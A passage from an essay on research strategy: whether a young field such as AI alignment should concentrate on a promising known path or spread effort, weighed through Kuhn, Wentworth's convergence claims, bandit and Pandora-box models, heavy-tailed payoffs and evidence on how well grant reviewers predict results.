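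Kuhn held that normal science, his name for research under a paradigm, doesn't aim at new facts or theories. It can still lead to them, because scientists who work closely within a theory learn exactly what to expect and can notice when something else happens. Suppose a theory predicts a reading of 10.00 and the true value is 10.05. With an instrument accurate only to within 0.5, the result will look like a success for the theory. Someone who trusts the theory enough to spend two years building a better instrument will find the discrepancy. A person with the better instrument but no theory will also read 10.05, but will have no reason to find it odd.

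The history of electricity after Franklin fits this account. According to Kuhn, once electricians agreed on Franklin's theory, they stopped arguing about fundamentals and became confident enough to do more precise and demanding work. They designed special equipment and used it more stubbornly than anyone had before. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". Franklin's theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but because it covered nearly everything else, this one case became a definite problem.

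Patents provide some evidence outside Kuhn's own cases. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) studied patents on buckminsterfullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and the related carbon nanotubes to learn whether new ideas come from combining distant kinds of knowledge or from searching deeply in one area.

Earlier studies had mostly counted how often later patents cited a patent. Kaplan and Vakili thought this measured a patent's economic value better than its novelty. To measure novelty separately, they identified the patents that started new topics. They did this with topic modelling, a computer method that finds topics in a collection of documents by analysing the documents' words.

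Patents that combined distant and diverse knowledge got more citations, but patents that started new topics were more likely to come from narrow search. These novel patents also tended to get more citations. Fewer than 1 per cent of the patents were breakthroughs in both novelty and citations, and these seemed to have the greatest effect on later inventions.

So narrow work produced new ideas more often than the usual theory of innovation predicts. But the study covers a single technology, and new vocabulary is an imperfect sign of a new idea. The study also supports depth more than it supports known paths, because Kaplan and Vakili compared narrow with wide search, and a group can search narrowly on a path that nobody else thinks is promising.

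Kuhn's argument has a similar gap. He gives each group a good reason to commit to something, but that doesn't mean all the groups should commit to the same thing. The Leyden jar came from a committed school, but the field was divided among several. If every electrician in 1735 had belonged to the friction school, they would have put off the work that led to the jar.

His account may also fit modern research less well than eighteenth-century research. The chapter *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) argues that Kuhn assumed individuals working within isolated disciplines, so his argument doesn't necessarily hold for collaborative and interdisciplinary science. In a team, one person could work closely within a theory while another looks for alternatives. The four researchers might be able to divide their work this way, though each part would then have fewer people.

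### Whether results create paradigms

Another argument for concentration is about how a field develops shared standards. In his advice to newcomers, Wentworth says they will have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, or ways of thinking about the problem. He considers this discussion necessary for spreading ideas and eventually creating a paradigm.

Another alignment researcher objected that this gets Kuhn wrong. The objector argued that a field gets a paradigm when somebody solves a problem that rival camps already consider important, because that success shows that at least part of the solver's frame is right. Exchanging ideas until everyone agrees on some weighted average of their frames doesn't produce one. The objector advised researchers to talk to other camps mainly to learn which problems those camps care about, and then to work on those problems with their own frames,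 but conceded that people have to develop a frame first.

This is a good argument for depth, since solving a hard problem usually takes longer than describing a new approach to it. It also gives people who like exploration a reason to wait. If one group's success gave the field shared standards, later explorers could tell much more easily whether a path had failed or they had tested it badly, so a year of exploring would teach the field more than it does now.

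Franklin's success with the Leyden jar supports the case for concentrating on promising known paths. Kuhn says that a theory must seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm, though it needn't explain every fact. Alan Turing's work on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, a problem about mathematical proof that David Hilbert had posed, is another example. To solve it, Turing had to define a computer rigorously, and Nielsen says this prepared the way for a new discipline. Mathematicians already cared about the problem, so they had a reason to take his strange idea seriously.

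But solving an important problem doesn't always change a field. Nielsen thinks that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't much change why number theorists do number theory. He also thinks that Turing's paper on computation and David Deutsch's on quantum computing contributed more by outlining a new way of doing science than through the problems they solved.

The advice to work on problems that rival camps recognise would also have been bad for the fluid school in 1735. Fluid theorists who wanted to impress the friction school would have worked on attraction instead of conduction, and might never have tried to bottle the fluid. Rival schools could be asked to explain the striking Leyden jar once it existed, but the fluid school produced it by working on a problem that others thought unimportant.

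Early success can mislead too, because a group may have solved an easy problem. Suppose a path has a 10 per cent chance of being good, meaning that it leads to what researchers in the field are after. If 90 per cent of good paths and 70 per cent of bad ones would solve the early problem, solving it raises that chance to only 12.5 per cent. If half of the good paths and 5 per cent of the bad ones would solve it, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. The two results might look equally impressive to outsiders. In a young field, people often can't tell how hard a problem was until several other groups have tried it, so concentrating after the first success can be premature. It can also lead to streetlighting, or working on problems where progress is easy instead of those that matter most.

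### When researchers converge

If researchers tend to reach similar views after thinking about a problem for a long time, that may be a reason to pursue the paths they favor. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth said that people's views converge the longer they work on alignment. He compared this to working through the possible moves in a game. Newcomers start by asking how to make an AI do what we want, and they see which obstacles keep coming up only after following several lines of thought.

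Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from extremely different directions and were working on basically the same problem. They all wanted to know what abstraction is and where the concepts people use to describe the world come from. Wentworth called this convergent evolution.

If experienced people keep choosing the same problem because each finds it the most promising, a funder who sent some of them elsewhere just to make the field more varied would be paying them to work on problems they consider less promising. That is hard to defend unless the funder thinks the researchers' judgement is poor or that the field needs fewer people on the problem they chose.

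The convergence is stronger evidence that a problem is promising if the researchers reached it independently. If three people each chose at random from ten problems, all three would choose the same one only 1 time in 100, so agreement between independent researchers would be striking. But if they had all learned from a teacher who favoured that problem, they might agree whether or not it was a good one.

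When an interviewer pointed out that Wentworth's views were close to those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, he said he hadn't developed them completely independently. He had read a set of essays popular in MIRI's community about ten years earlier, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. But he added that many people with about the same exposure, including plenty of MIRI's own employees, had not come to similar views.

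That reply shows that exposure alone doesn't produce agreement, but it also weakens the claim that people converge. Wentworth explains the disagreement by saying that most of the others haven't thought far enough yet. He may be right, but if we assume this of everyone who disagrees, no amount of disagreement could be evidence against the claim. People who think a field is going in the wrong direction are also more likely to leave it, so those who remain will agree more over time even if nobody changes their mind.

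Researchers can also converge on a problem without making much progress on it. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's research programme, formalised proofs for several of the programme's theoretical results but criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

In his advice to newcomers, Wentworth says that the field needs people with new frames, because he is fairly sure the current ones aren't enough. This is compatible with focusing on the most important problem, since people can agree on which problem that is and still try many different ways of solving it.

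## The case that the payoffs decide

The worked examples so far give opposite advice because they make different assumptions about what a success is worth. People who hold the third position, that the payoffs decide, think this is the whole answer. The same chances of success can justify opposite policies, depending on how results turn into value.

### Ten teams and two ways of counting

Suppose a funder supports ten teams. The known path has a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and each unfamiliar path has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others. A team succeeds if its path is sound and fails otherwise, and all successes are equally valuable.

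With an *additive payoff*, the values of all the results are summed. A field that catalogues the side effects of drugs has roughly this payoff, because each finding helps somebody regardless of what the other teams find. With a *best-result payoff*, only the best result counts. For example, if ten teams are trying to prove the same theorem, one proof is enough.

| Division of the ten teams | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
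|---|---|---|
| All on the known path | 4.0 | 40% |
| Five on the known path, five on separate unfamiliar paths | 2.5 | 65% |
| One on the known path, nine on separate unfamiliar paths | 1.3 | 77% |
| All on separate unfamiliar paths | 1.0 | 65% |

If the payoff is additive, the funder should put every team on the known path. A team there produces 0.4 successes on average and a team elsewhere produces 0.1, so she loses 0.3 expected successes with every team she moves. She has to accept a 60 per cent chance that all ten teams fail together, but no other division of the teams produces more successes on average.

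If only the best result counts, nine of the ten teams on the known path are redundant, because they succeed only when the first one does. Moving them to nine separate unfamiliar paths raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − (0.6 × 0.9⁹), or 77 per cent.

An equal split, with five teams on each path, is best in neither case, but it can be best if the funder cares about both getting at least one success and the total number. Suppose she values having at least one success at 1 and adds a bonus for each success. She should keep one team on the known path if the bonus is below about 0.09, and all ten if it is above 0.2. The equal split is best only if the bonus is between about 0.12 and 0.13.

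A funder who doesn't know which payoff applies has a better reason to split the teams. A five-five split gives her 63 per cent of the highest possible additive payoff and 84 per cent of the highest possible best-result payoff, while either extreme policy does badly if she guesses wrong. But putting seven teams on the known path and three elsewhere would give her 78 and 73 per cent, which is a better worst case. Her uncertainty is therefore a reason to mix, but not specifically to split the teams equally.

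An additive payoff favours the path with the highest average, which isn't always the known one. If a success on an unfamiliar path were worth more than four times as much as one on the known path, all ten teams should explore, even though nine in ten would fail. The additive figures also assume that the tenth team on a path contributes as much as the first, which is often false.

A field looking for its first paradigm seems closer to the best-result payoff. Electricians needed one theory as good as Franklin's, and a second equally good one would have added much less. But the 77 per cent figure depends on everyone being able to tell when a team has succeeded, and people in a field without a paradigm often can't.

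Suppose other researchers recognise each team's success only half the time. The spread-out teams then have a 50 per cent chance of producing a recognised success, down from 77. For ten teams on the known path, the chance is still almost exactly 40 per cent, because if the path is sound all ten will succeed and somebody will almost certainly notice at least one. The best division is now three teams on the known path and seven elsewhere, which gives 55 per cent. The less often people recognise a success, the more teams the funder should put on the known path, but she should put all ten there only if the chance of recognition is below about 18 per cent. So the lack of shared standards, which makes it hard to trust the known path's reputation, also makes exploration less productive.

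### Paths that fail together and paths that need many people

The nine unfamiliar paths may all depend on one idea, as several lines of work in 1735 depended on the idea that electricity is a fluid. If all nine succeed or fail together, the nine teams share a single 10 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success falls from 77 to 46 per cent. The expected number of successes is still 1.3, so the average payoff would be the same for a funder with an additive payoff.

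But if the paths all succeed or fail together, one team is enough to test the idea behind them. With nine teams on the known path and one on any of the others, the chance of at least one success is the same 46 per cent, and the expected number of successes rises to 3.7. A list of twenty directions with different names may contain only three or four independent bets, and a funder who counts each name as a separate bet will overestimate the gain from spreading teams across them.

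Suppose again that the paths are independent, but that a path yields nothing unless five teams work on it. Nine teams on nine separate paths would produce nothing. The funder can cover only two paths, and if she picks the known path and one unfamiliar path, the chance of at least one success is again 46 per cent. If three teams were enough, she could cover the known path and two others, and the chance would be 51 per cent. This is another form of the argument for depth, and it applies whether or not anyone can judge which paths are promising.

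### Weitzman's rule for trying one path at a time

The ten teams all start at once, but people can often try one path, look at the result, then decide whether to try another. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved this version for the best-result payoff. He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, like the two in the earlier example from Scully and Terenin. She can stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the largest prize she has found.

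Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value, z. This is the prize Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about opening the box. If waiting costs nothing, z solves

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where X is the prize in the box and E means the average. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on z, counting zero whenever it wouldn't. Pandora should always open the box with the highest z next, and stop when her best prize is larger than the z of every closed box.

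For example, suppose each path costs 1 to try. One pays 10 with probability 0.5, and the other pays 100 with probability 0.03.

- For the first path, 1 = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z is 8.
- For the long shot, 1 = 0.03 × (100 − z), so z is about 67.

Pandora should try the long shot first, although it pays only 3 on average and the other path pays 5.

If she starts with the likelier path, she will want to try the long shot next whatever she finds, since even a prize of 10 is far below 67. She therefore always runs both trials. If she starts with the long shot, she has a 3 per cent chance of finding 100 and not needing the second trial. Her expected gain after costs is 5.88 in this order and 5.85 in the other. The order therefore matters little, but starting with the likelier path and stopping if it pays 10 would reduce her expected gain to 5.

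In Weitzman's example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha also costs less to develop and takes one period instead of two. If the firm could develop only one of them, alpha would have an expected value of 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if it can develop both in sequence, it should start with omega, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

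A box's place in the order doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, because Pandora can ignore any prize below z. This bears on the complaint that many unfamiliar paths are useless, because a path that usually yields nothing can rank as high as one that usually yields something mediocre if they have the same chances of a very good result.

The rule also explains why, in the earlier example, a group with twelve years did best by starting with the known path. If all successes are worth the same and all trials cost the same, the path with the highest z is the one most likely to succeed. But a fairly small difference in value can reverse the order. Suppose a success on the known path is worth 1, each trial costs 0.05, and the chance of success is 40 per cent on the known path and 10 per cent on the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar path should then come first if a success there is worth more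 than about 1.4. With an additive payoff, it would have to be worth more than 4.

Weitzman lists several conditions under which the rule fails. If Pandora can open only some of the boxes, she may do better to choose the safer ones, as the firm did when it could develop only alpha. A deadline has a similar effect. If the boxes are related, he thinks it plausible that she should start with one that tells her a lot about the others, but doubts this can be turned into a simple rule. And if she can collect some of the rewards while still searching, she might do better to start with a cheap, safe project that pays a modest income.

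In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber studied payoffs that depend on all the prizes. They found that a rule like Weitzman's is best for every set of costs and prizes only if the payoff is a sum over all the prizes plus an extra amount for the largest. Subtracting the summed part from the cost of opening each box then turns the problem back into Weitzman's original one.

Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, considered a searcher who may take a box without looking inside. The best order for opening boxes and the best point to stop can then differ from Weitzman's. Researchers do something similar when they adopt an approach without testing it, which saves them the work of a test but risks a disappointment that the test could have prevented.

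### When a few results are worth most of the total

Payoffs are *heavy-tailed* when a few rare ones make up much of the total. Suppose two kinds of research have results with the same average value. In one, the values follow an exponential distribution, so very large ones are extremely rare. In the other, they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, so results twice as large are about 2.8 times rarer, whatever size you start from. The table gives the expected value of the best result as a multiple of the average.

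| Independent tries | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 19.3 |

If only the best result counts, a funder gains much more from extra tries when the payoffs are heavy-tailed. In the exponential case, the nth try adds 1/n of an average result. If each try costs a tenth of an average result, the tenth try adds only as much as it costs, so the funder should stop there. In the Pareto case, about 210 tries would be worth funding at the same cost per try.

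The best number of tries also depends on their cost. If each try in the exponential case cost a twentieth of an average result, the funder should make twenty tries instead of ten. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) likewise found that when the values of outcomes are skewed, the best number of trials falls as the cost of each rises. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) advised the US Air Force to pursue several designs in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

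Heavy tails also affect which path to choose. Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, studied a bandit problem in which only the largest reward counts. In the long run, the gambler should look for the machine with the heaviest tail, which needn't have the highest average reward.

For example, suppose results on path A follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3, while results on path B follow a Pareto distribution with an average of 2. After ten attempts, the expected best result is 8.8 on A and 8.4 on B, so A is slightly better. After twenty attempts, it is 10.8 on A and 13.2 on B. So a small group should choose A, and a large field that will make a hundred attempts should choose B.

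It is hard to learn from experience that B is the better path. Half the results on B are below 1.1, while half of those on A are above 2, so after a few tries B will usually look worse. Baudry and colleagues show that comparing the largest results found so far can mislead for a long time, although they give a more reliable method for large samples. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee doing as well in the long run as someone who knew the best machine from the start. A field with a few dozen results is unlikely to have enough data to measure the tails of its paths, so anyone who defends an unfamiliar path by its heavy tail needs some other reason to think the tail is heavy.

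Heavy tails can favour many small trials even when every result counts. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) considered a firm that has a limited number of users to test ideas on and adopts every idea that looks good. It can test a few ideas accurately or many ideas roughly. If most good ideas are only slightly good, a rough test won't distinguish them from bad ones, so the firm should run a few large tests. If most of the value comes from rare, enormous successes, even a rough test will reveal them, so the firm should test as many ideas as it can.

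*A/B Testing*, an earlier draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), places the dividing line at the third moment, the average of the cubed values. Small tests are better if this average is infinite, as it is for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 or less. The researchers examined about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and estimated an exponent between 1 and 2. Bing was typically testing each idea on about 20 million users, and they concluded that it should run more tests with fewer users in each.

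This is evidence that a mature product can have very heavy-tailed payoffs, but a young research field differs from Bing. Most importantly, Bing can measure a big success in a week, even in a small test, while a rough trial of a new research path may reveal nothing, however good the path is. In that case, small trials are the wrong policy. The quality of ideas may also fall as people test more of them, because they have probably tested their better ones already. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) raises this possibility for firms that increase their number of tests tenfold.

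The payoff to the researcher may differ from the payoff to the field. Mandler (2011) argues that scientists who choose the project with the highest expected value will tend to make slight variations on existing work, even when a new line of research would eventually produce more. New lines are riskier, which makes them more likely to lead to valuable follow-up projects, but much of that value may go to other people. Competition can have the opposite effect. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that if the market gives the winner all the benefits of a discovery, the quality of discoveries will vary too much and too many people will discover the same thing. When a field's payoff depends on its best result, researchers should spread out across different projects, but rewarding only the winner isn't necessarily a good way to get them to do so.

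### Results now or a better choice later

It also matters whether results count while people are still learning. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of several face creams. Patients in the first trial need a cure, so every inferior treatment does real damage. The cream testers lose very little, and the company mainly cares about which cream it will sell afterwards.

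In bandit problems, regret is the amount lost by not choosing the best option. *Regret minimisation* means keeping the total loss during the trial as small as possible, as the doctors should. An "arm" is one of the slot machines, and *best-arm identification* means finding the best one as reliably or quickly as possible, regardless of the losses along the way.

Suppose one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent, and a doctor has 100 patients. If she gives each treatment to 50 of them, she expects five fewer cures than if she had given everyone the better one. If she correctly suspects which treatment is better and gives it to 90 patients, she expects to lose only one cure, but she learns less because only ten people get the other treatment. Her chance of identifying the better treatment from the results is about 84 per cent with the even split and about 72 per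 cent with the uneven one. The even split loses four more cures now, but it should produce more cures overall if more than about 330 later patients will receive whichever treatment she recommends.

Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. The smaller the total loss a strategy guarantees during the experiment, the larger the possible loss from its final recommendation. To improve the recommendation as fast as possible in the long run, people must keep giving every option a fixed share of the trials. To keep losses during the experiment low, they should let the number of trials of inferior options grow only logarithmically, so that doubling the experiment's length adds just a few more.

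*Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (Yang, Tan and Jin, 2024) reports a related tension. Someone who wants to identify the best option with high confidence while losing as little as possible needs disproportionately many trials, because she limits her losses by repeating the option that looks best, which teaches her little about the others.

These results are probably the best mathematical support for equal effort. If results don't count until people have chosen a path, and there are many trials, dividing the trials equally is a good policy even though some options look worse. But Bubeck and colleagues also found that with a small or moderate number of trials, strategies that favour the apparently better options can make better final recommendations than an equal division. This second finding is more likely to apply to a young field, which can manage few serious trials.

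Whether research resembles the treatments or the creams depends on how people use early results. If a field's work is useful only after somebody finds the right approach, losses during the search matter little. If hospitals or engineers use each year's findings, every year the field spends on an inferior path leaves them with worse findings to use.

### Studying one path while working on another

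In all these bandit problems, people learn about an option only by choosing it. In practice they can often learn about it in other ways, as when an investor studies a company without buying its shares. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, worked out what changes when someone can exploit one project while exploring another. In their model, an agent invests in one of two projects. She also has a separate, limited amount of attention, which she can use to study either project. Studying a project eventually produces conclusive news about whether it is good.

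In the earlier example, a known path yields 0.5 a year and an unfamiliar one yields either 1 a year or nothing. Suppose the agent discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and news about a path arrives after one year of study on average. If she can learn about the unfamiliar path only by working on it, she should move there whenever its chance of being good is above about 8 per cent, which is close to the threshold from the earlier Gittins index calculation. If she can study it without working on it, she should start studying it at once but keep working on the known path until that chance reaches 50 per cent. The ability to study a path from outside therefore strengthens the case for exploring it, while making it less worthwhile to move people there before they know more.

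When both paths are uncertain, the agent should study whichever is more likely to give her news that changes what she works on. Suppose the known path has a 0.8 chance of being good and yielding 1, and the unfamiliar one has a 0.1 chance of being good and yielding 2. If good and bad news arrive equally fast and the two paths are equally quick to study, she should study the unfamiliar one while working on the known one. If news about the unfamiliar path arrives only a quarter as fast, she should study the known path first. Lizzeri and colleagues show that scoring each path separately, as the Gittins index does, cannot identify the right one to study, because the value of studying one path depends on what the other offers.

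They also prove that as long as the agent can spend some attention on a path she isn't working on, she will eventually end up on the better path. Without that freedom, she may settle permanently on the worse one. However, the result requires an agent who lives long enough to benefit. A series of people with short careers may each study whatever produces news soonest, and never learn about a slower but better path.

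The model fits a large funder better than the four researchers with one year of funding. Any week they spend studying an unfamiliar path is taken from work on the known one, so attention and investment come from the same budget. A funder can pay a few people to read, run pilots and talk to outsiders while the main groups continue. But the model also assumes that study eventually settles whether a path is good, which isn't guaranteed in a pre-paradigmatic field.

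### Paths that can do harm

So far, the only loss from a failed path has been the time and money people spent on it. Weitzman's rule doesn't need to include bad outcomes because Pandora can leave a poor prize in its box, but someone who causes an accident can't decline the result.

Weitzman mentions in a footnote that his equations can also include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and destroys all the rewards. In the earlier example, the long shot had a reservation value of 67. With a 1 per cent chance of such an accident, that value falls to about 50, and with a 5 per cent chance it falls to about 24. Above about 16 per cent, it drops below 8 and the likelier path should come first.

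He applies the same reasoning to an old puzzle about a gold-mining machine that may break down permanently after digging out any mine. The best plan is to start with the mine that has the most gold per percentage point of risk. If two paths are equally good, people should try the safer one first, so that they have already collected something if the riskier one ends the search.

This calculation still assumes that the accident can destroy only what the searcher would have gained. Any damage to other people has to be subtracted as well. The long shot pays 3 on average and costs 1, so its expected net gain is 2. A 1 per cent chance of doing damage worth 200 to others cancels that gain, so the path isn't worth trying, even though it has a small chance of a very large prize. An argument for exploring that ignores the worst outcomes therefore works only if those outcomes are harmless, and people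 know least about that when nobody has tried the path.

### Which conditions favour which policy

Even if the payoffs decide, someone has to find out what they are. Researchers in a young field may disagree about whether results add up, how heavy the tails are, or which paths share an assumption, just as they disagree about which paths are promising. But several of these questions are easier to answer than whether a particular path will work. A funder can usually tell how many people a serious attempt needs, what it costs, and whether anyone is using the early results. The table shows which way each condition pushes if the others stay the same.

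| Condition | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Every result counts | Concentrate on the path with the highest average, often the known one |
| Only the best result counts | Spread over many paths, including the known one |
| People often fail to recognise a success | Put more teams on the known path |
| Unfamiliar paths stand or fall together | Test the shared idea once, and keep most teams on the known path |
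| A path yields nothing without many teams | Try fewer paths |
| People can try paths in sequence and keep the best result | Try long shots with large prizes early |
| All successes are equally valuable and only one is needed | Start with the best chance of success for the cost |
| A few results make up most of the value | Try more paths, with smaller trials if a small trial can reveal a big success |
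| Trials are cheap | Try more paths |
| Results matter while people are still learning | Favour the path that now looks best |
| Only the final choice of path matters | Divide trials more evenly, especially if there will be many |
| People can study one path while working on another | Study the unfamiliar path and keep the main work on the known one |
| Little time is left to use a discovery | Stay on the known path |
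| A trial could end the whole search | Try safer paths first |
| A trial could harm people outside the field | Leave the path alone unless the expected gain exceeds the expected harm |

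## Can anyone tell in advance which directions are promising?

People who want to concentrate on the most promising directions assume that someone can identify them, while people who want to divide effort equally doubt it. If the doubters are right, the known path's advantage over the others is smaller than it looks. Most researchers' judgement is probably somewhere between reliable and useless, so we need to know how good it is and what a field should do if it is mediocre.

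### Why the favourite is usually overrated

Suppose reviewers rate twenty paths, and each rating equals the path's true worth plus an error. The average path has a worth of 0. True worth and error both have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, so half of the variance in the ratings is noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a path's worth is

rating × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error)

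So if reviewers rate a path 2 units above average, we should expect it to be only 1 unit above. It probably got its high rating partly because it is good and partly because the reviewers erred in its favour.

The top-rated path is especially likely to have benefited from such errors. On average, the top-rated path of the twenty will have a rating of about 2.6 and a true worth of about 1.3. It is still a good choice, because a funder who picked at random would expect a worth of 0, and one who could see every path's true worth would get about 1.9. Following the ratings therefore gives her about 70 per cent of the possible gain.

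The calculation changes if some ratings are noisier than others, as ratings of unfamiliar paths probably are. Suppose the error variance is four times as large for an unfamiliar path as for a known one. Ratings of 2 and −2 for the unfamiliar path then mean an expected worth of only 0.4 and −0.4, respectively. So if a known and an unfamiliar path have the same high rating, the known one is the better bet, but a low rating is only weak evidence against an unfamiliar path.

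Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. With four such reviewers, an average rating of 2 means an expected worth of 1.6. But if half of each reviewer's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, the expected worth is 1.2, and a thousand reviewers would raise it only to 1.3. Reviewers from the same school are likely to share mistakes.

It is realistic to assume that reviewers' scores are about half noise. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review a tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) attributed about 50 per cent of the variance in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.546, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, after adjusting for reviewers'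 habits of scoring high or low. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were accurate, because both committees could make the same mistake.

### When a trial misleads

People who try a path instead of guessing what it is worth still have to judge how the trial went, so doubts about ratings may favour exploration less than they seem to.

The earlier example, with a sure 0.5 a year against a 30 per cent chance of 1, assumed a perfect trial. Suppose instead that the value of the work becomes clear only much later, and that after a year the four researchers judge the unfamiliar path correctly with probability q, whether it is good or useless. If they judge it good, the chance that they are right is

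0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q))

They should stay on the path only if this is above 0.5, which requires q to be above 0.7. If they are less accurate than that, they should return to the known path whatever they conclude from the trial, so it has no option value and they lose 0.2 by running it.

| Accuracy of the trial | Chance the path is good if they judge it good | Expected gain in each later year | Horizon must exceed |
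|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0 | never worthwhile |
| 75% | 56% | 0.025 | 9 years |
| 80% | 63% | 0.05 | 5 years |
| 90% | 79% | 0.10 | 3 years |
| 100% | 100% | 0.15 | 2.3 years |

Poor judgement therefore hurts exploration as well as concentrating on a few paths. Someone who argues that nobody can recognise a good path can't also assume that explorers will recognise one when they find it.

A second trial year can make up for an unreliable first one. If the researchers judge a path correctly 70 per cent of the time and work for another year whenever the first looks good, two good years in a row raise the chance that the path is good to 70 per cent. The plan is then worthwhile over seven years or more. This holds only if the two judgements are independent, and a group that misreads its results in the first year may well make the same mistake in the second.

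Approving useless paths also does explorers more harm than missing good ones. If they never approve a useless path but miss half of the good ones, trying the unfamiliar path is still worthwhile over four years or more. If they recognise every good path but also approve half of the useless ones, the trial is worthless, because a path they approve has only a 46 per cent chance of being good.

Some good paths will fail a short trial. James Rothman, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in medicine, said he had five years of failure before his first sign of success (quoted in Franzoni and Stephan, 2021, *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*).

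### What grant reviewers can predict

The largest body of evidence on judging promise comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. Panels of scientists score each proposal, and the NIH converts the score into a percentile, where 0 is best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the percentiles of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, a percentile about 10 points worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. The reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

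Reviewers were somewhat better at predicting rare successes. The same 10-point difference was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers can recognise only safe, moderately good work, and it matters a great deal if a few results make up most of a field's value.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this range, the percentile explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more cited half would have a better score than one picked from the less cited half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987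 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

These findings are compatible. In the reanalysis, each percentile point worse was associated with about 10 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile got nearly 100 more on average than grants at the 15th. That is a large difference for a funder with thousands of grants, but the standard deviation of citations in the full data was 574, so it is almost useless for predicting which of two particular grants will do better. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Jeremy Berg, whose own study of one NIH institute had found no link between scores and output, compared the task to picking stocks. The four researchers are choosing only one path, so an average difference like this would help them much less than it helps a funder.

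Both studies probably understate how well reviewers can predict results, because they include only funded grants. Reviewers had already rejected most of the weak proposals, and nobody knows what those would have produced. If scores and results were normally distributed and the NIH funded the top fifth, the correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would be about 0.19 across all proposals. This is only a rough correction, because citations are far from normally distributed. Even with a correlation of 0.19, a reviewer choosing among the twenty paths in the earlier example would pick one worth about 0.35 on average, compared with 1.3 when the ratings were half noise.

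Reviewers may also be better at rejecting weak work than at ranking strong work. In the NeurIPS data, the correlation between scores and later citations was 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence interpreted the difference this way, although the narrow range of scores among accepted papers could also explain much of it.

Chance plays a large part in which applications near the funding line succeed. Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated how 2,705 Australian applications would have fared with different reviewers on the panels. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 per cent would sometimes have lost it. Danthi and colleagues (2015) studied something close to an experiment at an American institute, which used extra government money to fund 165 grants it would otherwise have rejected. They found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these and 458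 grants that had met the usual standard.

### Rejected papers and lone enthusiasts

People who distrust panels sometimes suggest trusting one enthusiastic reviewer instead. A *golden ticket* lets each reviewer save one proposal that the others would reject, on the idea that an average hides what the lone supporter has seen. Wang (2026) tested part of this idea in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, using 10,625 papers that another machine-learning conference, ICLR, rejected between 2017 and 2024.

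Wang asked which papers the conference should have accepted if it had had 10 per cent more places each year. One rule was to accept the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another was to accept papers whose highest score was far above the next highest, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. Wang compared both rules with a lottery and measured success by each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions, usually two years later.

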